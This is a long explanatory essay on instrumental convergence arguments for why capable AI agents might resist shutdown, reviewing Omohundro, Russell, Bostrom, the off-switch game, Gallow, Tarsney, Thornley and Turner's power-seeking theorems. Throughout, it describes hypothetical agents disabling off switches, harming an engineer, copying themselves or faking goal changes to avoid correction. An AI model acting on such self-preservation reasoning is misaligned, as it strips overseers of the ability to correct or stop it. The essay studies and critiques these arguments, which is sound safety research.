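# Why a capable agent would resist being switched off: the instrumental convergence arguments

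## How a goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. The standard example is staying in operation. An agent that has stopped running can do nothing more to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so a capable agent may have a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody built it to care about survival. The thesis matters for safety because an off switch is the simplest control people have over a machine.

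The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper he posted in 2007 and published in 2008. His example, which he also used in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so any action that lets someone unplug it is very bad by its own standard. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that if the robot expects its engineer to keep trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill the engineer, because its goal counts only chess wins and puts no negative weight on murder.

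In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), an article for *Scientific American*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot whose only directive was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. His lecture slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, present the argument as a syllogism: the robot must fetch the coffee, it cannot do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable the switch.

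A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, such as the coffee. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal, such as keeping the switch out of reach. A convergent instrumental goal helps with many different final goals in many different situations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later based a general thesis on this idea. Shutdown resistance is any action an agent takes to make its own shutdown less likely, such as cutting a wire or persuading the operator not to use the switch. Omohundro's own word was "drive", by which he meant a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it, rather than an urge like hunger or fear.

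### From a goal to self-protection

Omohundro argued that capable machines would come to weigh up their futures in this way. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A powerful system can also change its own software. A better algorithm would improve everything it does afterwards, but a bad edit could permanently turn it against its present goal, so it has a reason to model itself carefully and to make its goals explicit. If it has several goals (he imagines a robot that plays both chess and checkers), it needs a common scale for trading one against another. A utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, is such a scale.

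The next step relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns expected utility, the value of an action's possible outcomes to the agent, each weighted by its probability. As Omohundro states it, an agent either behaves as if it maximised expected utility or can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel only to return to where it started. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that some competitor is exploiting at the time. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for all of them, and Omohundro expected it to end up close to the economist's rational agent. Such an agent would protect itself because a future in which it is switched off has low utility.

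This is the weakest part of the argument. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh thought it nearly certain that an AI system could develop Omohundro's drives, but they thought extra assumptions were needed to show that it very likely would. An agent that is exploitable in theory may lose little in practice. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't generally lose money to the same trick again and again. An agent that is not yet an expected-utility maximiser might also think it dangerous to become one, since it could permanently lose any value it failed to write into its new utility function.

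Omohundro's argument about shutdown doesn't need most of this. A machine can compare a future in which it is on with one in which it is off, and pick the one with more chess, without having consistent preferences over every conceivable choice. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) makes the simpler argument that if an agent's goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, it should try to stay on. This version leaves out the downsides of trying to stay on.

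### Four conditions

With the price put back in, the argument has four premises. An agent has sufficient reason to resist shutdown when all of them hold:

1. The agent chooses its actions by their expected effect on its goal.
2. The goal is better served if the agent keeps running.
3. The agent can affect its shutdown and knows it.
4. The expected gain from resisting exceeds its cost, including the cost to anything else the agent values.

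Russell's robot makes the fourth condition easy to calculate. Let a delivered coffee be worth 1 and an undelivered one 0. Let *p* be the chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers, *q* the chance that resistance works, and *c* what resistance costs, whether or not it works. A robot that does not resist delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *p*. A robot that resists fails only if the shutdown comes and the resistance does not work, so its expected utility is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*) − *c*. The difference between the two is *pq* − *c*, and the robot does better by resisting when

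*pq* > *c*.

If *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.02, the robot's expected utility is 0.97 with resistance and 0.90 without, so it resists. If *c*, the utility lost by resisting, rises to 0.1, expected utility with resistance falls to 0.89. The robot then leaves the switch alone, even though its errand and its chance of losing power on the way haven't changed.

For a robot with a sole directive, *c* covers only lost time and perhaps some spilled coffee. It may be close to 0, and then even a very small chance of shutdown is enough to make the robot resist. Omohundro's chess robot turns murderous for the same reason. Both examples depend on the robot caring about nothing except its goal. If it also gives weight to the safety of bystanders or the wishes of its owner, harming them adds to *c*, and the inequality can fail. If the errand is worth *V* instead of 1, the robot resists when *pqV* exceeds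 *c*, so a fixed *c* prevents resistance only while *V* is low enough. The robot that complied when *c* was 0.1 would resist for an errand worth 2, since 0.18 is more than 0.1.

### The charge of projection

Many critics think these arguments attribute human nature to machines. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and that AI systems never needed one because they never went through natural selection. They added that intelligence helps an agent achieve a goal but doesn't determine the goal, and that among animals the urge to dominate seems to correlate more with testosterone than with intelligence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry made a similar argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026), an essay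 named after the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who sees no law requiring intelligent agents to become "ruthless conquistadors".

The point about instinct does not answer Omohundro or Russell, because neither of them assumes a survival instinct, and the four conditions do not include fear or a wish to live. Russell calls the machine's wish to preserve itself "not innate" and derives it from the errand it is given. LeCun and Zador hold that intelligence can serve whatever goal people give it. Russell starts from the same premise in the coffee argument and asks what serving the goal would involve. Omohundro also applied his reasoning to committees and companies, which have no instincts of their own.

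In the public debate that followed the 2019 article, Russell described a toy problem in which an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human has some small chance of switching it off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The agent's best solution is to press the button. In the notation above, *c* is 0 and *pq* is not 0. LeCun answered that the agent has no reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived, and that only a foolish designer would leave safeguards out of the objective, much as only a foolish carmaker would leave out the brakes. Zador added that a robot that attacks people invites retaliation. These are good points, and each bears on one of the four conditions. Condition 2 no longer holds once the errand is finished, while safeguards and the risk of retaliation weigh against condition 4.

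Put this way, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Omohundro expected bad results from his drives only if designers failed to counter them with prosocial terms in the utility function. The camps disagree about how reliably designers can do this. LeCun expected them to correct an objective as problems surfaced, as legislators amend laws. Russell holds that people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly, and an omitted term adds nothing to *c*.

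Boudry goes further than LeCun and Zador, and the strongest part of his case depends little on evolution. He thinks the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". An animal's goals persist from one situation to the next, while a chess program's "goal" covers only one game, or even one move. No chess engine has ever resisted a reboot, even when it was about to win. Designers, he says, should give AI systems similarly limited goals, to be pursued only while the system is running and always subject to further instructions. They might also set the reward to zero for any resistance.

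A goal of winning at chess does not by itself make a machine resist being switched off. An ordinary chess engine is a counterexample. It can only choose moves on a board, and its calculations don't include the plug, so condition 3 fails. Omohundro's robot, however, can act in the room where the plug is.

Conditional goals are more serious because they could remove condition 2 altogether, but only if they are worded correctly. A robot whose goal is to deliver as many coffees as possible while it is running will still deliver more of them the longer it runs, so adding "while running" is not enough. The designers would have to score a run that ends on request as highly as one that continues, or make obedience to the request part of the goal. The penalty clause acts on condition 4 instead. If resisting reduces the payoff to 0, the robot compares 0 with 0.90 and complies. But the clause covers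 only what its designers thought to count as resistance. Omohundro noted that a system can also protect its goal by copying itself or by building proxy agents, and a rule about off switches might not cover either.

Copies can also weaken an agent's reason to avoid shutdown. If a replacement would fetch the coffee just as reliably, shutting down the first robot does little to hinder the goal, and condition 2 is weak. Omohundro granted that losing one copy among many is less of a catastrophe, but he thought each copy would usually still protect itself because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

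Omohundro allowed for other exceptions. An agent whose final goal is to turn itself off has no reason to stay on. In the 2008 lecture he also listed three odd cases in which an agent would alter its own utility function, which it would otherwise protect. One is an agent whose utility depends on what its stored utility function contains. Another is an agent that saves memory by deleting parts of the function it expects never to use. The third is an agent in a conflict that adopts a taste for retribution and lets its opponent know, to deter attack. Omohundro called goals such as turning oneself off "perverse" and thought them irrelevant to most real systems. That dismissal is too quick, because there are goals between self-destruction and playing chess no matter what. Playing chess until someone asks you to stop is one, and it isn't perverse, since it is roughly what most owners of a chess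 robot would want.

### An agent unsure of its own goal

Russell's coffee robot is also certain that coffee is what matters. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines what happens without that certainty. In the paper, a robot's goal is to benefit a human, but it does not know whether the action it is considering would do so. It can act at once and bypass her, announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

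Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits for a human who stops only bad actions, it collects +10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, for an expected value of 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch in working order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Waiting gives the robot free information, which never lowers the expected value of a decision. The human's choice is informative because it depends on whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

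The table extends the example to a robot that grows more confident and a human who makes the wrong call one time in ten, in either direction.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the robot is certain that its action is good, waiting has no advantage even with a perfect human, and any chance that she will stop a good action makes bypassing her the better choice. In this symmetrical example, the robot should wait as long as the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch, and most people would agree. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch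 Game* (2017) extended the model to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The coffee argument relies on the robot's certainty about its objective to satisfy condition 2. A robot that is certain can only lose by being shut down, whereas one that doubts its plan and trusts the human's judgement can benefit, because the shutdown would prevent a mistake. However, a robot much less sure than its evidence warrants is of little use to anyone. The model also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide whether to go ahead.

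In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) raised a further objection by showing that the result fails if the robot's starting beliefs are wrong. In one of his examples, a sign error in the formula for scoring outcomes makes a disastrous action look good whatever the human does, so the robot ignores the order to shut down. He argued that people want an off switch precisely in case the designers have made a mistake, so an incentive that works only if they have made none is no substitute for a working switch.

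## From one goal to almost any goal: Bostrom's thesis

Coffee and chess are hand-picked examples. The argument applies to capable agents in general only if condition 2, that the agent's goal is better served if the agent keeps running, holds for most of the goals such an agent might have. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom claimed that it does, and called this claim the instrumental convergence thesis.

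Bostrom's thesis is that attaining any of several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. When he restated the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he changed "many intelligent agents" to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" without changing the substance. In a commentary on the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher compares these shared means to eyesight, which has evolved repeatedly because it is useful in nearly every environment.

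Self-preservation comes first on Bostrom's list, ahead of cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He claims only that, under many conditions, an agent would care to some degree about its survival as a means to its goals.

The instrumental convergence thesis depends on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. If every sufficiently intelligent agent instead came to want what is good for people, capable agents would share a final goal, and whether they resisted shutdown would depend on that goal alone. Bostrom replies that an agent could plan superbly and still fail to grasp moral truths, even if those truths would motivate anyone who grasped them.

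The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not imply anything about which are likely, and Bostrom notes that some may be hard to build. Much of the later dispute comes from attempts to argue that because almost any goal is possible, almost any goal is as likely as any other.

### Surviving and keeping one's goals

Bostrom's case for self-preservation follows Omohundro's and covers any goal that extends some way into the future. He distinguishes self-preservation from "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's present final goals. An agent that wants paperclips now will probably produce fewer of them if it stops wanting them tomorrow, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks that for software, goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival.

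Two cases show why. In the first, an office robot's final goal is that people get as many coffees as possible, whoever carries them. It would deliver 1,000 over the next year, but its owner plans to scrap it tonight and install a new robot with the same goal. The new robot would start a day late and deliver 996, so the shutdown means 4 fewer coffees. In the second case, the owner plans to switch the original robot off tonight and restart it tomorrow with the goal of delivering tea. The robot would survive with its memories intact, but people would get none of the 1,000 coffees.

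If resistance were certain to work but would lose the robot the equivalent of 10 coffees, the robot should accept being scrapped and resist being restarted. An animal with a survival instinct would do the reverse. So the robot's reason to resist depends heavily on what people plan to do after switching it off.

Goal-content integrity has exceptions too. Bostrom imagines agents that can inspect one another's goals. One of them might make keeping its agreements a final goal, because nobody would deal with it otherwise. By the same reasoning, an agent might make itself willing to shut down if people could read its goals and refused to run it otherwise. Danaher suspects that an agent in this position would only pretend to change and would keep its old goals in reserve. Bostrom's example avoids this problem only because the other agents can verify the change.

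### Useful to an agent, or pursued by it

Bostrom's inference from what is useful to what agents will pursue needs defending. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad splits the thesis into Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

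The gap is between condition 2 and condition 4. If an engineer asks an AI system to stop halfway through a research project, staying on would help the project, so Goal Realization holds. But the system will still stop if it cares enough about the engineer's authority. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent may not resist shutdown even if survival serves one of its goals, because its choice depends on all of its goals and how it weighs them. The premise is even harder to defend in the cases that worry people most, where the agent's actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Such a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent that resists shutdown in these cases must care very little about human welfare or have another goal that outweighs it.

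A defender can reply that Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he has scruples that outweigh the money, and we can't assume that a machine would have such scruples or that they would outweigh its other goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney reconstructs the worry roughly as the argument that if agents tend by default to pursue something, and giving them the right values is hard, then developers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to give agents the right values.

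This reply is sound, but it doesn't prove Goal Pursuit. Some defenders try to prove it by supposing that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources or safety with few drawbacks, so that condition 4 would usually hold. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about drawbacks is already a claim about the agent's desires. Orthogonality was supposed to rule out such claims, just as it rules out assuming that a capable machine would be reluctant to hurt anyone.

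### Goals drawn at random

Gallow models ignorance about an agent's goals by granting, for the sake of argument, that its desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether rational choice alone would make some actions more likely than others. His agent, Sia, assigns a utility to each possible world, or complete way things could turn out. The draw favours no world. Each world's utility has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and is independent of the other worlds' utilities. Sia then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

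Gallow proves that, given any two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This includes a one-off choice between staying on and shutting down. The worlds in which Sia is off are assigned values in the same way as the rest, so they are no worse on average.

Biases appear once there are more than two options, or a series of choices. Gallow finds three.

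Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages of random numbers vary less than the numbers themselves. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds. An action with a wider spread is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect is small in Gallow's illustration, where Sia chooses the three available actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

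Sia also leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives Sia two possible worlds to choose from, while changing them leads to a single third world. If the values Sia assigns to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.

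The last bias is towards choices that leave more options open later. In one example, Sia can take each day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next. With ten different prizes and nothing else at stake, there is only a one in ten chance that Sia wants the first prize most, so it will very probably wait.

This last bias, towards choices that might lead to more options, is not a bias towards survival, even though a dead agent chooses nothing. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival. In Gallow's counterexample, Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and every other plan begins with roulette. A Sia that picks a whole plan and sticks to it will therefore probably start with roulette. So will many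 that reconsider at each step, although they are more likely to take the safe option.

He does accept that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires, as in the case of the robot restarted for tea. Even there, he warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some grains of truth but is mostly false.

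That verdict relies on an odd picture of goals. Someone who wants coffee ranks the worlds with coffee above the worlds without it, so you can infer a good deal about how much they like other worlds from how much they like one. Gallow draws Sia's desires at random, which rules out any such pattern. Sia is as likely to want to be off at noon as to want coffee at noon, and it has no projects in the ordinary sense. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a related reply. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early sets the goal back, so the reason to persist comes from the goal itself and doesn't require a bias across all goals. The paper concedes to Gallow that this gives the agent an incentive but doesn't predict what the agent will do.

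### When staying on keeps every option open

Tarsney also works with random goals but assumes less about them. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of a fixed set of outcomes. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change the probability. An agent indifferent between all outcomes has probability zero, but the distribution rules out no other pattern of utilities in advance. The utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

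Whether random agents prefer to stay on depends heavily on the tree. Suppose a warehouse robot can leave the shelves as they are (A), sort them by size (B) or sort them by colour (C). If someone shuts it down, the result is A. If it stays on, it can choose any of the three, including A by doing nothing, so no agent strictly prefers shutdown. Leaving aside goals that rate two outcomes exactly equal, one third of random agents like A best and don't mind whether they are on or off. The other two thirds strictly prefer to stay on. If the indifferent agents toss a coin, five in six of all agents stay on.

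Now suppose A is an inspection that engineers can carry out only while the robot is off. If the robot stays on, it can still get B or C, but no longer A. Two thirds of random agents still prefer to stay on, but the remaining third now prefer to shut down, and would give something up to do so.

| Result of shutdown | Choices if it stays on | Strictly prefer staying on | Indifferent | Strictly prefer shutdown |
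|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B or C | 2/3 | 1/3 | none |
| A, available only when off | B or C | 2/3 | none | 1/3 |
| An even chance of A, B and C | A, B or C | all | none | none |

In the last row, shutdown leaves the outcome to chance, so any agent that cares about the outcome at all can do better by choosing it.

Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent faces two options, one of which ranks higher by some goal. The goal is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to choose it. He proves that having a larger menu is strictly convergent when the larger menu includes everything on the smaller one, as in the table's first row, and absolutely convergent when it extends the smaller one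 in every direction, as in the last row. In the inspection case, the larger menu includes the smaller one only if the outcomes are relabelled. Such relabelling guarantees only weak convergence in general, although in this case a random agent is more likely to choose staying on.

The stronger results apply to survival if an agent that stays on could always, by doing nothing, produce the same consequences as being shut down. Tarsney calls this assumption "a modicum of idealization". Gallow doesn't allow it, because he counts "on and idle" and "off" as different worlds, and Sia may care which one it is in. This disagreement explains much of the difference between their conclusions about survival. The assumption is reasonable for a goal like tidy shelves, which doesn't depend on the robot's own state. But it is wrong for any goal that includes doing what the owner asks, since a robot that ignores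 a request to shut down and then sits still has not done what the owner asked.

Real choices usually involve giving up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all of them. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One path lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other three. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first path, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Predicting the choice requires some knowledge of which kind of agent is more common, so we can't predict it if we know nothing about agents' goals.

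The problem is smaller for agents close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the example would want absolute power, as would almost any other agent, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as good. The convergence argument therefore predicts most about a system that could control almost everything if it stayed on, and much less about one that would remain a single actor among many, because seeking power in that position is risky and means giving up other things worth having.

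### An agent that doesn't care about shutdown

An obvious remedy is to build an agent that doesn't care whether it is shut down. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines why this is difficult. He proves three theorems about agents that have a shutdown button, without assuming that the agents maximise expected utility. The theorems rely on the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
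|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It thinks at least one step ahead | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such | 1 |
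| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between prospects it rates equally makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X over Y | 1 |
| Completeness | It can compare any two prospects, if only to rate them equal | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | It cares only about how far it achieves its goals at each step and when shutdown comes | 3 |
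| Patience | It will sometimes give up something now for more later | 3 |

In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Say the chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. An agent that prefers the button unpressed, however slightly, will try to prevent a press. An agent with the opposite preference will try to cause its own shutdown, which is also a problem for anyone who wants to use it. Only an agent with no preference either way can be relied on to leave the button alone because it has no motive to do otherwise.

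The Second Theorem shows how rare such a lack of preference would be. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3. Since it prefers 4 facts to 3, it must also prefer a long run with 4 to a short run with 3, which gives it a reason to keep people away from the button. It can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

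Tampering usually requires the agent to give something up, so condition 4 might still fail. The Third Theorem concerns how much the agent would give up. A reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. If it is also indifferent to an extra step in which it finds nothing, it would give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from finding the 101. More patient agents would give up more, and people generally want patient agents because impatient ones are less useful.

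Designers can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correcting term that keeps the agent indifferent to the button whatever else changes, which violates Option Set Independence. Thornley sees some promise in this, but points to earlier work showing that such agents can still fail to shut down as intended. Designers could also try to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that the dislike was general enough to cover threats, decoy buttons and misleading arguments, or strong enough to withstand an unusually good opportunity.

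Thorstad thinks preferences that depend on a request deserve more attention. His dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. The goal of playing chess until someone asks you to stop has the same form. A robot with that goal needn't be indifferent between playing and stopping in general.

Thornley is exploring dropping the Completeness condition. Without it, an agent can have what he calls a preferential gap, in which it prefers neither of two prospects and still prefers neither when one is slightly improved. For example, an extra hundred dollars a year as a lawyer might not decide the matter for someone torn between careers in law and music. A fact-finding agent could likewise prefer 5 facts to 4 in runs of equal length, yet have no preference between any short run and any long one. It would then have no reason to give up anything for a longer run. *The Shutdown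 Problem* leaves open whether anyone can train a useful agent to have such gaps.

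## Theorems on how many goals favour staying switched on

Bostrom claimed that staying on serves a wide range of goals, but he didn't count them. Alexander Turner, a computer scientist then at Oregon State University, and several co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, most goals favour staying on.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give the simplest version of the count in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, using the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man straight away, or he survives and finishes with either an apple or a cherry. A goal assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in one of six possible orders.

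| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Two arrangements make death best, and four make survival best. In either row where death has the 10, swapping death's number with the apple's produces a goal that favours the apple, and swapping it with the cherry's produces one that favours the cherry. With *n* surviving outcomes instead of two, every goal that favours death has *n* counterparts that favour survival. If no two outcomes have the same utility, survival is best in *n*/(*n* + 1) of the arrangements, or 99% when *n* is 99.

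This is a count of goals, and it becomes a forecast only if every arrangement is equally likely. It also applies only to condition 2, that the goal is better served if the agent keeps running. Pac-Man loses nothing by dodging the ghost, so the example doesn't involve condition 4, which weighs what the agent gains by resisting against what it loses.

### Goals pursued over time

Most agents reach an outcome through a series of choices. To count goals in that setting, Turner, Smith and colleagues used a Markov decision process in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). In this model, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, assigns each state a number that the agent receives at every time step it spends there. A policy is a rule for which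 action to take in each state.

The discount rate, γ, determines how much future rewards count. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state. As γ approaches 1, the timing of rewards matters less, and in the limit only the average reward per step over the long run matters. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

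The theorems represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can't leave. In the model, an agent that has shut down keeps collecting that state's reward for ever, which is simply a way to represent how much the goal favours shutdown. Some reward functions give shutdown the highest reward of any state.

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an environment of eight states. From the start, the agent can shut down or go through a doorway into a room on the left or right, and it can't return to the start. The right-hand room has two places, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to step back at once if it visits the other.

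They measure how much control a state gives the agent by a quantity they call POWER. It is roughly how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can earn starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula leaves out *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

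Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent receives one such reward forever, so the POWER of shutdown is the average reward, 1/2. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in whichever place has the higher reward, so POWER there is the average of the larger of two such rewards, 2/3. At the left-hand resting place, POWER is about 7/12 when γ is close to 1, because the agent can spend only every other step in the second place.

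An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which it can reach three resting places, or to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of them. The second move is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the agent prefers the extra resting place to the other two.

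### What "most" means

POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only the function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state, shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its orbit, which is all the versions of it made by swapping its rewards between states. The orbit of the function that rewards only shutdown has eight members, one for each state that could hold the 1. If γ is between 0 and 1, one member favours shutdown, six favour one of the rooms, and the last, which rewards only the starting state, favours neither shutdown nor any room.

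An inequality holds for "most" reward functions, written ≥ₘₒₛₜ, if every orbit contains at least as many members that strictly satisfy it as members that strictly satisfy its reverse. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split qualifies. The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, for cases where people are unsure what the agent's goal is.

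The result on keeping options open, Proposition 6.9, compares two actions, *a* and *a*′, that the agent could take in state *s*. Suppose the futures available after *a* contain a copy of those available after *a*′, and the agent can enter the states beyond them only by taking one of these actions or an equivalent. Then, for every discount rate,

P(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(*s*, *a*′, γ),

where P(*s*, *a*, γ) is the probability that *a* is optimal in *s*. A future here is a discounted record of how often the agent visits each state. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns everything in the second set into something in the first. Action *a* also tends to lead to more POWER, provided the agent can't return to *s* after taking *a*′.

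The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one, since the agent can do everything there that it can do on the left and can also rest in the second place. Any reward function that makes the left room better therefore has a swapped counterpart that makes the right room better. But the proposition doesn't apply to comparisons between either room and shutdown. The agent has to pass through a doorway before settling in a room, whereas shutdown begins at once, so no swap of states turns one future into the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the symmetry this proposition needs.

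### From resting places to shutdown

Their Theorem 6.13 gets around the doorway by ignoring everything that happens on the way. It considers only long-run patterns, meaning the share of its time that the agent ends up spending in each state. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of patterns that the agent can reach. If *D* contains a copy of *D*′, and neither set shares any states with the other patterns worth choosing, then

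P(*D*, average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(*D*′, average),

where P(*D*, average) is the probability that a pattern in *D* gives the highest average reward. An agent that maximises average reward therefore tends to end up in the larger set.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state *x* in which the agent can stay. If it could also stay somewhere else, then

P(any pattern except staying in *x*, average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(staying in *x*, average).

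If there is a third such state, the reverse inequality fails. The example has four states where the agent can stay: shutdown, one on the left and two on the right. Shutdown is best only if its reward is higher than the other three, so when all the rewards differ, it is best in at most a quarter of the ways to arrange them among the four states.

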